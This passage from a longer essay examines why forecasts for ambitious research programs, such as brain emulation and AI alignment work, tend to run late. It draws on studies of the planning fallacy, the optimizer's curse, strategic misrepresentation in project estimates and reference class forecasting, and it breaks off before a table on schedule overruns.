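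The inputs were largely Sandberg's own guesses, and some of the results depend heavily on them. Hardware was the last part to arrive in 56 percent of the futures where emulation succeeded, and neuroscience was last in 35 percent. When Sandberg used a different set of historical computer prices, neuroscience became the most common bottleneck, at 51 percent, though the median date moved only from 2064 to 2059. The same change raised the share of futures in which hardware never became good enough from 20 to 51 percent, so the model is little help in estimating the probability that emulation never arrives.

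Sandberg also had doubts about taking an outside view of the neuroscience. Scanning resembles other engineering projects, such as the effort to read the human genome, but nobody knows what kind of problem interpreting a scan is. By the time researchers find out which past projects it resembles, it may be too late for the comparison to help.

### What exists in 2026

The table shows how uneven progress has been. It combines figures from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons.

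| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Recorded at single-neuron level | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 300 | About ten complete maps | About half | Basic behaviours in a virtual body |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Complete map expected in 2026 | About 80 percent of the brain | Basic models of the whole brain |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete maps of a female brain and a male nervous system | Less than the whole brain | Responses in feeding and grooming |
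| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, out of more than 400 | Up to about 1 million neurons | Pieces of cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent | A tiny fraction | Whole-brain runs with guessed wiring |

Even the better recordings usually last only minutes or hours, and they often sample each neuron 1 to 30 times a second, which is too slow to catch every firing. The most useful data come from recording an animal's brain and then mapping the wiring of the same brain. A group from Harvard, Janelia and Google has done the first step, recording about 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish. The recording took hundreds of attempts, and the work has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

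The 2024 fly model predicted which neurons respond to sugar using little more than the brain's wiring. Mineault explains that its makers gave every neuron the same electrical properties and scaled all the connections by a single number, which they found by trial and error. Eon Systems used this model for its virtual fly, but built-in routines produced the walking. Eon's model had none of the roughly 15,000 nerve cord neurons that turn the brain's commands into leg movements in a real fly. According to *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, a short script with rules such as "if dusty, groom" would have produced much the same video.

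That nerve cord is part of the male fly map described in the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Within days of its release in September, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault looked for the code behind these demonstrations and concluded that most did not run the full loop from sensing to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had trained on one song and made little use of what it saw.

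Eon's next forecast is a mouse emulation within about two years, or by roughly 2028, a timeline that Gizmodo called ambitious "to put it mildly". A program at the US National Institutes of Health aims to have scanned about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by then. Unless somebody maps the rest much sooner than that program plans, Eon will have to guess most of the wiring, and the result would not be an emulation in the sense used here.

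### The current estimates

Forecasts for mapping the mouse brain have shortened quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, estimated that a complete map would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to correct the computer's tracing of the neurons would cost $7–21 billion, more than 95 percent of the total.

Schons now estimates that mapping a whole mouse brain would take about five years and $100 million. AI tools do much of the checking, a swelling gel enlarges the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can image it, and protein labels give neurons distinct colours. The estimate is still an inside view, since nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain. Elsewhere in the same essay, Schons puts the cost of the first map in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which would still be a small fraction of Wellcome's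 estimate.

Schons's schedule starts with emulating a fly or larval fish, which could take three to eight years, finishing between 2029 and 2034. If that works, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these dates optimistic. The mouse emulation could easily take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, which could push it to the late 2090s. Costs could be ten times higher.

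This is a much better kind of forecast than Markram's, which gave one date for the final result and no intermediate results to check. If there is no convincing fly or fish emulation by 2034, readers of Schons will know more than a decade ahead that the human date is at risk. The budgets also show that the dates depend on money that funders have mostly not committed. And the long range for the human brain at least accurately reflects how little anyone knows about the later steps.

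The estimate is still incomplete. Schons gives no probability that the small-brain emulation will succeed, so readers can't work out the chance of a human emulation by 2050 from the essay. The ranges also have no probabilities attached, so a delay of "20 to 50 years" could describe the likely outcomes or the worst ones. Markram's overrun multiplier will be about 4 if the late 2040s estimate is right, and close to 9 if the delay lasts the full 50 years.

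The mouse date looks especially likely to slip, because recording has not sped up the way mapping has. The Allen Institute in Seattle estimates that researchers can record about 100 times as many neurons in small animals as they could 25 years ago. At that pace, going from 1 million mouse neurons to all 70 million would take about another 23 years, until about 2049. Even that date is optimistic, because current methods also sample too slowly and light does not reach the deeper parts of the brain.

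Schons agrees that recording every neuron in a mammal will remain infeasible in the near term. The plan is to infer the activity of larger brains from their structure and chemistry, which researchers can measure in dead tissue. Schons calls this speculative. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom had already listed a demonstration of it among their milestones.

Research on learning, which the fly models largely leave out, is further behind. Researchers want to watch the same connections change over hours or days, but the microscopes that map a whole brain's wiring work on dead tissue and so capture a single moment. Finishing a mouse map in five years instead of 17 would give modellers better data sooner, but it would bring the emulation forward by 12 years only if the recording and learning problems were also solved by then.

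## Why people underestimate how long their own work will take

Markram and Wentworth both knew their fields well and still set dates that passed without the promised result. Psychologists have studied this kind of error since the 1970s, when Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977, published as a paper in 1979). They noticed that scientists and writers keep underestimating how long a project will take, even after missing many earlier schedules. They argued that planners focus on the current project and neglect how long similar ones took.

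People usually plan as if nothing will go wrong. Suppose ten independent problems could each delay a project, and each has a 10 percent chance of happening. The chance of avoiding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so a planner who correctly judges each one unlikely will still probably finish late.

Kahneman recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'* that a team of his own underestimated how long its work would take. He assembled the team in the 1970s to write a high-school textbook on judgement and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked everyone to write down privately how long the team would take to submit a finished draft. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

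One member, Seymour Fox, was an expert on curriculum development, and his answer was in that range. Kahneman then asked him how other teams like theirs had fared after reaching the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the textbook.

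The overrun multiplier was about 4. The book never served its purpose, so its maturation time never ended. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke. Fox's own estimate is more revealing, because he knew those figures and still wrote down about two years.

### Theses, essays and bicycles

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, looked for the same error in ordinary tasks. They asked 37 psychology students finishing their honours theses when they would submit them. The students also predicted when they would submit if everything went as well as possible, and if everything went as badly as possible.

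| | Average number of days | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| If everything went well | 27.4 | 11 percent |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 30 percent |
| If everything went badly | 48.6 | 49 percent |
| Actual time | 55.5 | |

The average thesis took about 1.6 times as long as its author expected. Fewer than half of the students finished by their worst-case date, which almost all of them should have beaten. The averages leave out four students who had still not finished when the researchers stopped keeping records two semesters later, so the real delay was longer.

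Students who predicted later dates generally did finish later, with a correlation of 0.77. Schedules might therefore help a funder judge which of several teams will finish first, even if all the dates are too early.

In another of their studies, students named tasks they meant to finish within a week, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. They expected the schoolwork to take 5.8 days, and it took 10.7. They expected the other tasks to take 5.0 days, and those took 9.2. On average, the students were 70 to 74 percent sure of meeting their predicted dates, but they met only about 40 percent of them. Students who knew that the researchers would check their predictions were just as optimistic as the rest.

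### Competing explanations

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation implies that people making a prediction mostly imagine how they will succeed. Buehler and colleagues tested this by recording students thinking aloud as they made predictions. On average, 71 percent of a student's thoughts were plans for getting the work done, 3 percent were about possible obstacles, and 1 percent were about past problems. This fits the explanation well but doesn't prove that imagining success caused the errors. Students who mentioned past experience were no more likely to finish on time, though so few mentioned it that the comparison is weak.

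People may also remember their delays but dismiss them as exceptions. An academic who got nothing done last weekend because the in-laws were visiting will expect to get more done once they leave. The same students explained one of their own delays and one of a friend's. Independent raters judged the causes they gave for their own delays to be more temporary (4.7 against 3.8 on a seven-point scale) and more specific to the task. But the students chose which delays to describe, and may have picked unusual ones.

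Michael Roy, Nicholas Christenfeld and Craig McKenzie argued instead in 2005 that people do consult the past but remember tasks as shorter than they were. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018), in *Time Predictions*, describe a related experiment in which people folded one, three or nine paper rabbits without learning how long they had taken. When they predicted the time for three more, those who had folded one guessed too high, while the others guessed too low, especially those who had folded nine. With practice, people may come to remember many small steps as a few large ones. Pianists similarly overestimated the length of newly learned pieces by 48 percent and underestimated pieces they knew extremely well by 19 percent.

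Faulty memory cannot fully explain why people underestimate how long their work will take. Students in another of Buehler's experiments remembered finishing short assignments about a day before the deadline, and they finished the new one three to five days before it. Predictions based on those memories would have been too pessimistic, yet the students still expected to finish earlier than they did. The two sets of results also concern different quantities, because folding a rabbit is continuous work, while the date someone hands in an essay depends largely on when they start and what interrupts them.

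Planners can also leave out steps. In 2004, Justin Kruger and Matt Evans studied this by having people list the parts of a task, which psychologists call unpacking, before predicting how long it would take. In one unpacking experiment that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, people expected to need about eight and a half minutes to format a document, while others who were reminded of details such as italics and special characters expected to need about 13.

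Wishful thinking probably contributes too. When researchers offered some people money to fold paper quickly, those people predicted shorter times than others but took about as long. *The Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier et al., 2008) offers an economic account in which rewards for speed make the error worse and rewards for accurate prediction reduce it. But in one experiment that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report, people paid for accuracy gave predictions that were too long and less accurate.

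Several of these explanations could be true at once, and they need different remedies. Keeping better records would correct a faulty memory, but it would do little for someone who reads the records and decides that the current project is different.

### Where the bias shrinks or reverses

The planning fallacy is less universal than is often assumed. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen systematically reviewed studies of predicted working time in *From Origami to Software Development* (2012) and found no general tendency to underestimate. Predictions were typically wrong by 20 to 30 percent, in either direction. People often overestimated how long small tasks would take, but software projects of at least 100 working hours had a median overrun of about 20 percent.

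Part of the reason is that laboratory tasks are short and leave little room for surprises. Penalties for underestimating also matter. Waiters tend to exaggerate how long customers will wait for a table, because customers get angry when they wait longer than promised. Many of these studies also measured hours of work, which leaves out the weeks when nobody is working on the project.

Some of the evidence that the error grows with the size of the project is a statistical illusion. Suppose ten workers each do an identical job that should take 100 hours. The unlucky ones take longer. If we then measure the size of each job by how long it took, the "large" jobs will be the ones that overran, although all ten were the same. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen compared 13 studies of size and overrun. All seven that measured size by actual time or cost found that people underestimated larger tasks more. Studies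 that used predicted time or cost found little or no such effect.

Controlled experiments avoid this problem and still show an effect. People counting sheets of paper, for example, were more optimistic about large stacks than small ones. But counting even a large stack is a small task, and Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen do not know whether the effect contributes to overruns in large projects.

### Which corrections work

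Buehler and colleagues tried to correct the bias. They gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away. One group predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled when they had finished similar assignments. A third group did the same, then worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual and described a plausible way that could happen. In a follow-up, other students predicted when members of the first group would finish.

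| Who predicted | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted date | Average error in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students without a prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29 percent | 1.8 days |
| Students who recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38 percent | 2.0 days |
| Students who connected them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60 percent | 1.9 days |
| Observers | 8.5 | 6.8 | 68 percent | 2.7 days |

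Remembering the past made no reliable difference by itself. Connecting it to the new task removed the average bias and doubled the share of students who finished by their predicted date. Individual predictions were no more accurate, because some students became too pessimistic while others were still too optimistic. This correction would help a funder with 50 projects a lot, since the errors would roughly cancel out, but it would help less with a single moonshot, whose predicted date could still be badly wrong.

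The observers made the opposite error, predicting dates 1.7 days too late on average. Nearly half of them mentioned the other student's past performance while predicting, compared with 2 percent of the students doing the work. In the essay *Planning Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends asking experienced outsiders, who he says are often much more accurate than the planners. Buehler's observers were less optimistic but no more accurate. But they were students judging strangers from a few notes, so the experiment is a weak test of how accurate somebody like Fox could be.

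Listing the steps in a project often makes time predictions more accurate. According to Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, predictions were on average 10 percent too low in projects that used checklists and 38 percent too low in projects that did not. Some of that gap may exist because careful managers use checklists. In an experiment with office work, predicting each task separately reduced underestimates from 13 and 26 percent to 0 and 8 percent. In a similar experiment where people already guessed slightly too high, the same method made their guesses worse. Splitting up a task seems to lengthen predictions whether or not they were too short.

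Planning exactly when and where each step will happen can also make people more optimistic about the finishing date, because they then expect events to follow the plan. At least two studies found that imagining what might go wrong did not improve estimates. Asking for a long list of risks may even do harm, since people who struggle to think of a twelfth risk may conclude that the project is safe.

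### Why a safety margin often fails

Most people who know about the planning fallacy add some extra time. Kahneman and Tversky warned that this is rarely enough, because the corrected estimate stays too close to the original. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it is hard to resist. In an experiment by Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, software professionals estimated how many hours a project would take. Some first heard how many hours the customer expected and were told to ignore that figure. The median estimate was 160 hours among those who heard no figure, 300 among those who heard 800, and 60 among those who heard 4.

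A margin added to an estimate can still be too small. When the thesis students imagined that everything went badly, they added 14.7 days to their estimates, but they needed 21.6. The more cautious members of Kahneman's committee probably added a few months, but the project needed another six years. Multiplying the estimate, as Wentworth did for one smaller project, makes the margin grow with the project, but the multiplier is a guess unless it comes from past projects.

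Kahneman and Tversky proposed starting from the other end. The forecaster takes the average for similar projects and moves it toward the intuitive estimate only as far as such estimates have proved reliable. If A is the average, E the intuitive estimate and r the correlation between past estimates and outcomes, the corrected figure is

A + r × (E − A).

For Kahneman's committee, E was 2 years, and A was about 8.5 years if the midpoint of Fox's range is close to the average. With an r of 0.3, chosen only for illustration, the corrected estimate is 8.5 + 0.3 × (2 − 8.5), or about 6.6 years. This estimate does not include the 40 percent chance of never finishing. Kahneman and Tversky had not tested the procedure systematically when they proposed it, and it depends on having a sensible A.

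### From student essays to decades of research

A thesis has known steps, and thousands of students have finished one. Nobody has emulated a human brain or proved a general-purpose AI system safe, and some of the necessary steps are still undiscovered. Planners can't use a checklist to catch these, as they could with steps they had only forgotten. Leaving out steps is therefore likely to be a more serious problem in a moonshot than in a thesis, and much harder to correct.

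Deadlines also limited how late the students could be. Students with outside deadlines for their schoolwork predicted that they would finish in 5.9 days, but they took 11.0. The work was due in 12.9 days on average, and 81 percent of them met the deadline. A student can write faster as a deadline approaches, but a mathematician can't count on finding a missing theorem faster because a deadline is near. The thesis multiplier of 1.6 is therefore not a reliable estimate of a moonshot's overrun, or an upper limit on it.

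Researchers on long programs get few chances to learn from their mistakes. Someone whose projects last 15 years might see two or three results in a career. Weather forecasters, by contrast, find out every day whether they were right, and Kahneman and Tversky found them to be a rare case of well-judged confidence. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe software professionals who estimated how long tasks had taken, giving ranges they were 90 percent sure were right, and learned the answer after each one. The actual time fell within their ranges for 64 percent of the first ten tasks and 81 percent of the last ten of 30.

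Experts also tend to assume normal conditions in their forecasts and to regard anything else as outside their responsibility. A student who does this might ignore the chance of illness, while someone planning a research program ignores the chance of leadership changes, lost funding and cancelled projects. Such events ended or redirected several alignment programs well before their target dates.

There is much less direct evidence about forecasts that span decades. Researchers can test a prediction about an essay within weeks, but few have collected long-range research forecasts and waited for the results. Some long forecasts are also too pessimistic. For example, the Wellcome Trust's estimate for mapping a mouse brain is much too long if Schons is right. The experiments are good reason to suspect that a researcher's own date is too early, but they don't show by how much.

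Kahneman and Tversky recognised this difficulty in 1977. One of their examples was forecasting the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, an essentially unique event for which they thought there was little or no relevant record. They suggested that forecasters could sometimes get around the problem by predicting a different quantity. Two new technologies may be too different for their costs to be compared, but the percentages by which they exceed their budgets can be, because overruns depend partly on how realistically people plan.

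## How selection and incentives make published schedules shorter still

Published schedules are a selected sample, whereas the psychology experiments included every student's prediction. Researchers choose which programs to start, funders choose which to support, and both tend to favour programs that promise results soon. This selection makes the surviving schedules too short even if no forecaster is biased, and it also gives forecasters a reason to name early dates.

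### Picking the shortest estimate

Suppose a funder compares ten programs, each of which would really take 20 years. Each team's estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 years, and teams guess too high as often as too low. The funder backs the team with the shortest estimate. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the lowest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the winning estimate averages

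20 − 1.54 × 5 = 12.3 years.

The program then takes 20 years, an overrun multiplier of about 1.6, although nobody was biased. The winning team happened to make the most optimistic error.

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It grows with the number of options. According to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, the best-looking of three equal options falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and the best-looking of 30 by about two. If the example had 30 programs, the shortest estimate would be only about 10 years.

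The curse weakens when the options differ in true value, because the best one is then more likely to be chosen. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives figures for three options. When their true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54, and the chance of picking the best option rises from 33 to 73 percent. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, so the curse weakens less than Smith and Winkler first thought.

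Their remedy is to pull every estimate toward the average before comparing them, which statisticians call shrinkage. Suppose the true durations of such programs average m years with a standard deviation of τ, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of σ. If both follow normal distributions, the corrected figure for an estimate E is

m + w × (E − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

In the example all ten programs take equally long, so τ and w are both zero and every corrected estimate is 20 years. If the true durations also varied with a standard deviation of 5 years, w would be 25/50, or 0.5, and an estimate of 10 years would become 20 + 0.5 × (10 − 20), or 15 years. This correction has the same form as Kahneman and Tversky's, but the weight depends on how noisy the estimates are.

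Shrinkage can change which program looks fastest. Suppose a speculative program is estimated to take 10 years, with an error of 10 years, and a better understood one is estimated to take 13 years, with an error of 2. With the same m and τ, shrinkage raises the first estimate to 18 years and the second to 14. Moonshots usually resemble the speculative program. *The Winner's Curse and Cost Estimation Bias in Pioneer Projects* (1986) similarly concludes that among first-of-a-kind projects that go ahead, the more uncertain the cost, the larger the underestimate, even with unbiased estimators.

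Nobody knows m and τ for alignment moonshots, and the other teams' estimates are a poor substitute. If all ten teams overlook the same missing theorem, their average is also too short, and shrinking toward it won't remove their shared mistake.

In *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) tested how large the effect could be. They took 461 road and rail projects that had competed for places in a Swedish investment plan, treated the official figures as correct, and added random errors. They then picked the 100 projects with the highest apparent benefit-cost ratios. With errors of 30 percent, the chosen projects cost about 15 percent more than estimated, and with errors of 50 percent, about 30 percent more. Average overruns in 21 studies of real projects ranged from 0 to 50 percent, so selection alone could explain much of them.

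Stricter selection made the overruns worse. A funder who reacts to late projects by demanding more impressive plans will therefore be disappointed more often. Although the winners' estimates were too optimistic, using estimates to choose between projects still produced a much better selection than choosing at random would have.

Software companies face the same problem when they bid for work. In *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects*, Jørgensen (2013) concluded from a statistical model and an experiment with professionals that selection could explain much of the overrun in working hours. Few of the companies were aware of the effect.

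### Who joins a program

A similar filter operates before any funder sees a proposal, because people who think a route to safe AI is quick are more likely to found or join a program that follows it. Suppose many researchers consider a route that would take 20 years, and their guesses are normally distributed around that figure with a standard deviation of 5 years. If only those who guess less than 15 years join, the program attracts about 16 percent of the researchers, and the average guess among those who join is about 12.4 years. Averaging the team's guesses won't correct this, because everyone on the team passed the same filter.

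Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, presumes that optimists are more likely to become project managers and lobbyists, but does not measure how much more likely. People also leave projects when they lose hope. MIRI's leaders gave up their research push for that reason, and a later survey of people still working on similar ideas could easily have missed them.

Some founders are optimistic because they know something outsiders don't. A mathematician who has found a shortcut has good reason to expect quick results and to start a program, so the gap between insiders' and outsiders' estimates should not all be attributed to selection. The most useful people to ask are probably those who understood a program well enough to join it but decided not to, or who joined and left.

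### Shading the date to win approval

Strategic misrepresentation means knowingly understating time or cost to win approval or funding. The best evidence for it comes from transport projects. *Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2009) draws on interviews with officials, planners and consultants who had worked on large British schemes. One local planner said, "You will often as a planner know the real costs", but found it hard to report them because high costs reduced the chance of national funding. Another described approval as a test that required showing the project at its best. Consultants said their clients had asked them to focus on the benefits.

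Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, had earlier reported similar behaviour among people who forecast costs and passenger numbers for public transport in the United States. Politicians occasionally admit it too. When a San Francisco transit terminal went about $300 million over budget, the former mayor Willie Brown wrote that in civic projects "the first budget is really just a down payment".

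Flyvbjerg also concludes from the pattern of errors that forecasters had an incentive not to improve. In a sample of 258 transport projects, about nine in ten went over budget, and estimates did not improve over 70 years. He argues that honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the true cost, and that professionals who were merely optimistic should have learned from experience.

The interviews are good evidence that misrepresentation happens, but they can't show how much of the average overrun it causes. The statistical argument is weaker. Eliasson and Fosgerau point out that even unbiased estimates produce one-sided errors when somebody selects the projects that look cheapest. Selection could also explain why estimates haven't improved, since a forecaster who learns to be right on average will still lose contracts to whoever happens to guess low. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that deception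 occurs, but argue that overruns do not prove it.

Evidence about research grants is thinner and rarely concerns dates. In 2017 Jennifer Chubb and Richard Watermeyer published interviews with academics in Britain and Australia, many of whom described exaggerating the future impact of their work in funding applications. Nobody seems to have compared scientists' private estimates of how long their research will take with the estimates they give funders. Grants also have fixed lengths, so an applicant who expects a problem to take ten years will probably propose three years of work on it. Whether that is misleading depends on what the application promises by the end of year three.

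### The dispute over causes

Researchers who study large projects disagree about why they overrun. In 2018, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui called Flyvbjerg's findings "myths" and "fake news". Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* that the root cause is behavioural bias, in which they include deliberate misrepresentation, and not scope changes or complexity.

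Love and several colleagues, including Lavagnon Ika, put more weight on complexity, uncertainty and the limits of forecasting. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues summarise their case in *Reference class forecasting*. Estimators are sometimes too pessimistic, and the biases of the many people who contribute to a large project's estimate may cancel out. Projects also change on purpose during planning. If a town asks for an extra station, the railway will cost more than first estimated, but the increase is not an estimating error.

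Flyvbjerg has a good answer to part of this. Planners can't know in advance which tunnels will hit bad rock, but they do know how often it happens, and an honest planner would budget for it. This works less well for a moonshot, because nobody has a record of how often theories of agency turn out to need another major idea.

Part of the quarrel is about baselines. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer to measure overruns from the budget in the contract, an approach that shows how well the builders performed. Flyvbjerg and colleagues measure from the decision to build, to learn whether the people who made that decision were well informed. Anyone deciding whether to fund a moonshot needs the earlier baseline.

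Swedish data cast doubt on the simplest versions of both positions. Eliasson found that cost estimates rose by almost 60 percent on average between when a project entered the national plan and when it was ready to build. Final costs averaged only 4 percent above the ready-to-build estimate. The agency that makes the estimates gains little by understating them, since its budget does not depend on the figures for individual projects. Outside promoters may still have influenced the early numbers, because the government sometimes orders the agency to include a project in the plan before anyone has assessed it in detail.

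Costs rose by 20 percent or less in half of the Swedish projects, and the most common change was close to zero, but a minority became far more expensive. Eliasson infers that the early estimates described the most likely cost rather than the average. An honest researcher can make the same mistake with time. If a proof has a 60 percent chance of taking 10 years and a 40 percent chance of taking 30, the most likely duration is 10 years, but the average is 18.

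Better records could separate these causes.

| Cause | Expected pattern | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Estimates are right on average across all proposals but too short among the winners | Estimates and outcomes for programs that one funder rejected and another supported |
| Optimism | Private estimates are too short even when nothing depends on them | Sealed forecasts made before anyone applies for money |
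| Misrepresentation | Public dates are earlier than the same people's private dates | Internal forecasts kept alongside the proposals |
| Error and scope change | Delays come from surprises or additions to the plan | A log of how much time each change added |

Such records are scarce. According to Eliasson, Swedish project reports rarely record how much each change added to the cost. Eliasson also reports that overruns on Norwegian roads fell sharply after outside reviewers began checking initial cost estimates, so complexity had not made those overruns unavoidable. The reform does not show whether wishful or dishonest estimates were more common, because a good reviewer catches both.

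Cantarelli and colleagues consider the science far from settled. Their team includes researchers from both sides of the debate. Cantarelli co-wrote the 2018 reply to Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, while Jeffrey Pinto, writing with Ika and Love, has argued that bias and error work together. That combined view fits the evidence best, if it also allows for selection.

### Schedules worked backward from a deadline

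Alignment programs have a further reason to publish short schedules. Their results are useful only if they arrive before the AI systems they are meant to make safe, so a planner may start with the years they think remain and divide the work to fit. A planner who expects powerful AI in six years might allow two years for theory, two for a prototype and two for adoption. The schedule's length then comes from a forecast of when others will build powerful AI, even though it looks like an estimate of how long the work will take.

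Some published dates show signs of this. Anthropic set its 2027 interpretability target out of concern about how soon powerful AI might arrive, and the four years OpenAI gave its Superalignment team may be another example.

The deadline also affects which programs get proposed. A researcher who expects a program to take 40 years has little reason to propose it to a funder who expects powerful AI within ten. The programs that do get proposed will therefore make it seem that alignment research takes less than ten years.

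Forecasters can avoid the confusion by estimating separately whether a program will ever work and how long it will take if it does. Suppose a program has a 60 percent chance of never working and, if it does work, a 5 percent chance of finishing within six years. Its chance of being ready in six years is 0.4 × 0.05, or 2 percent. A six-year plan raises that chance only if it adds resources that speed up the work or settles for a smaller result, as Wentworth's fallback project would have done.

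Planners can be asked how long they would expect the work to take if powerful AI were 50 years away. If their answer is much longer than the published schedule, the schedule is probably a target. Similarly, if a program shortens its schedule whenever forecasts of powerful AI get shorter, without pointing to faster research, the schedule is a deadline rather than an estimate of how long the work will take.

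### Do alignment researchers deserve more trust?

There is a reasonable case that alignment researchers are candid about their prospects, which rail promoters seldom are. Davidad gave a 30 percent chance of success, a figure that someone trying to mislead a funder would be unlikely to advertise. Schons describes the essay's own dates for brain emulation as optimistic and says how much later they could be. MIRI announced that its research push had largely failed when it could have let the subject drop.

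Wentworth's eight-year estimate also appears sincere. He kept it private for a year, so he can't have meant it to impress anyone. The first part has already taken longer than he estimated, which optimism or the difficulty of the subject explains better than misrepresentation.

A researcher who admits that a program will probably fail can still be much too optimistic about how long success would take. Even a low estimate of the odds can be too high. When the possible payoff is enormous, a funder may gladly accept a 30 percent chance of success, but if the true chance is 3 percent, the researcher has overstated the program's expected value tenfold. The optimizer's curse applies to these probabilities too, because a funder comparing many long shots will tend to pick those with overestimated odds.

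When alignment researchers publish their odds, there is good reason to suspect them of misrepresentation less often than transport promoters. But publishing odds does not prevent selection or deadline-driven planning, which affect honest people too.

### Would honest schedules stop good projects?

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that ignorance of a project's difficulties could be useful. In a 1967 book about projects financed by the World Bank, he described a paper mill in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, that was meant to run on local bamboo. Soon after it opened, 85 percent of the bamboo flowered and died. The managers imported pulp, collected bamboo elsewhere and looked for faster-growing species, and the mill survived. Hirschman argued that the planners would probably never have built it if they had foreseen the trouble.

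He called this the principle of the Hiding Hand. People underestimate difficulties, but they also underestimate their own ability to solve problems, and the two mistakes roughly cancel out. If he was right, an accurate schedule could scare people away from work they would have finished.

Hirschman based the principle on 11 projects and later admitted that he had set out to celebrate development. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015) examined a much larger sample in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* and found that his pattern was rare. More often, planners had been too optimistic about both costs and benefits. Flyvbjerg's *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* covers 2,062 projects in 104 countries. On average, rail projects cost 40 percent more and attracted 34 percent fewer passengers than planned. The extra benefits did not outweigh the extra costs, on average, in any of the eight types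 of project.

The test measured benefits by first-year use, so it could miss a project that became valuable much later, a limitation that matters for research. Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, agrees that Hirschman's pattern sometimes occurs and denies only that it is typical. A supporter of moonshots could reply that the typical case is irrelevant because one huge success would make up for many failures.

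That reply is fair for research that stays valuable however late it arrives. A theory of agents that takes 40 years when its founders expected eight might still be a major advance in mathematics. But it would be a bad investment for a funder who needed it within ten years and turned down a less ambitious safety method that could have been ready in time.

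## Correcting an estimate with data from completed large projects

Kahneman and Tversky suggested comparing very different projects by the percentage by which they overran. Planners now do this in reference class forecasting, where they find out how far similar projects overran, then lengthen the new schedule or raise the new budget to match. The UK began requiring the method for large transport projects in the early 2000s, so there is now some evidence on how well it works.

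### From a plan to an allowance

*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) divides reference class forecasting into three steps: choose a reference class of completed projects, work out the distribution of their overruns, and place the new project in that distribution. A team that plans to open a railway 60 months after the decision to build it would start with the schedule overruns of completed railways.

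The team needs a class of completed projects that is large enough to give useful statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison. Oxford Global Projects' *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020) has schedule data on 133 railways. The consultancy's database includes the one Flyvbjerg built.

For each railway, the team calculates the overrun multiplier, then sorts the results. Half of these railways had a multiplier of 1.20 or less, and 80 percent had 1.61 or less.

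The team treats the new railway as an ordinary member of the class unless there is evidence that it is unusual. The schedule should be 72 months (60 × 1.20) for an even chance of opening on time, or about 97 months (60 × 1.61) for an 80 percent chance. The allowance is therefore 12 or 37 months, depending on how much risk the team accepts. Flyvbjerg would permit a smaller allowance only if the team could show that it estimates better than the people who planned the earlier projects.

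Flyvbjerg recommends the median for investors with many projects, because savings on one can pay for overruns on another. A single project needs the 80th percentile or higher. Time is harder to share than money, since finishing one safety program a year early does not give another program an extra year. A funder who needs one particular result before a deadline should therefore use a high percentile, even with a large portfolio.

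The choice of reference class can matter as much as the choice of percentile. Only eight of the railways with schedule data are British, and 80 percent of those eight overran by 17 percent or less. Using only the British railways would move the 80 percent date from month 97 to month 70. British railways may be more punctual, but eight is too few to tell. Oxford Global Projects considers 20 to 30 similar projects enough for a useful forecast.

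The same method works for budgets. Its first recorded use was in 2004, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed plans for a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25 percent for risk, giving about £320 million. Based on past rail projects, the budget needed to be £357 million for an even chance of being enough and £400 million for an 80 percent chance. The 80 percent figure doesn't limit how large the overrun can be in the other 20 percent of cases. The line that opened in 2014 was shorter than planned, mostly followed the same route, and cost £776 million. Inflation and work on a section that opened later explain part of the gap, but the allowance was still much too small.

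### How late large projects finish

The table gives schedule overruns from Oxford Global Projects, measured from the decision to build until opening.

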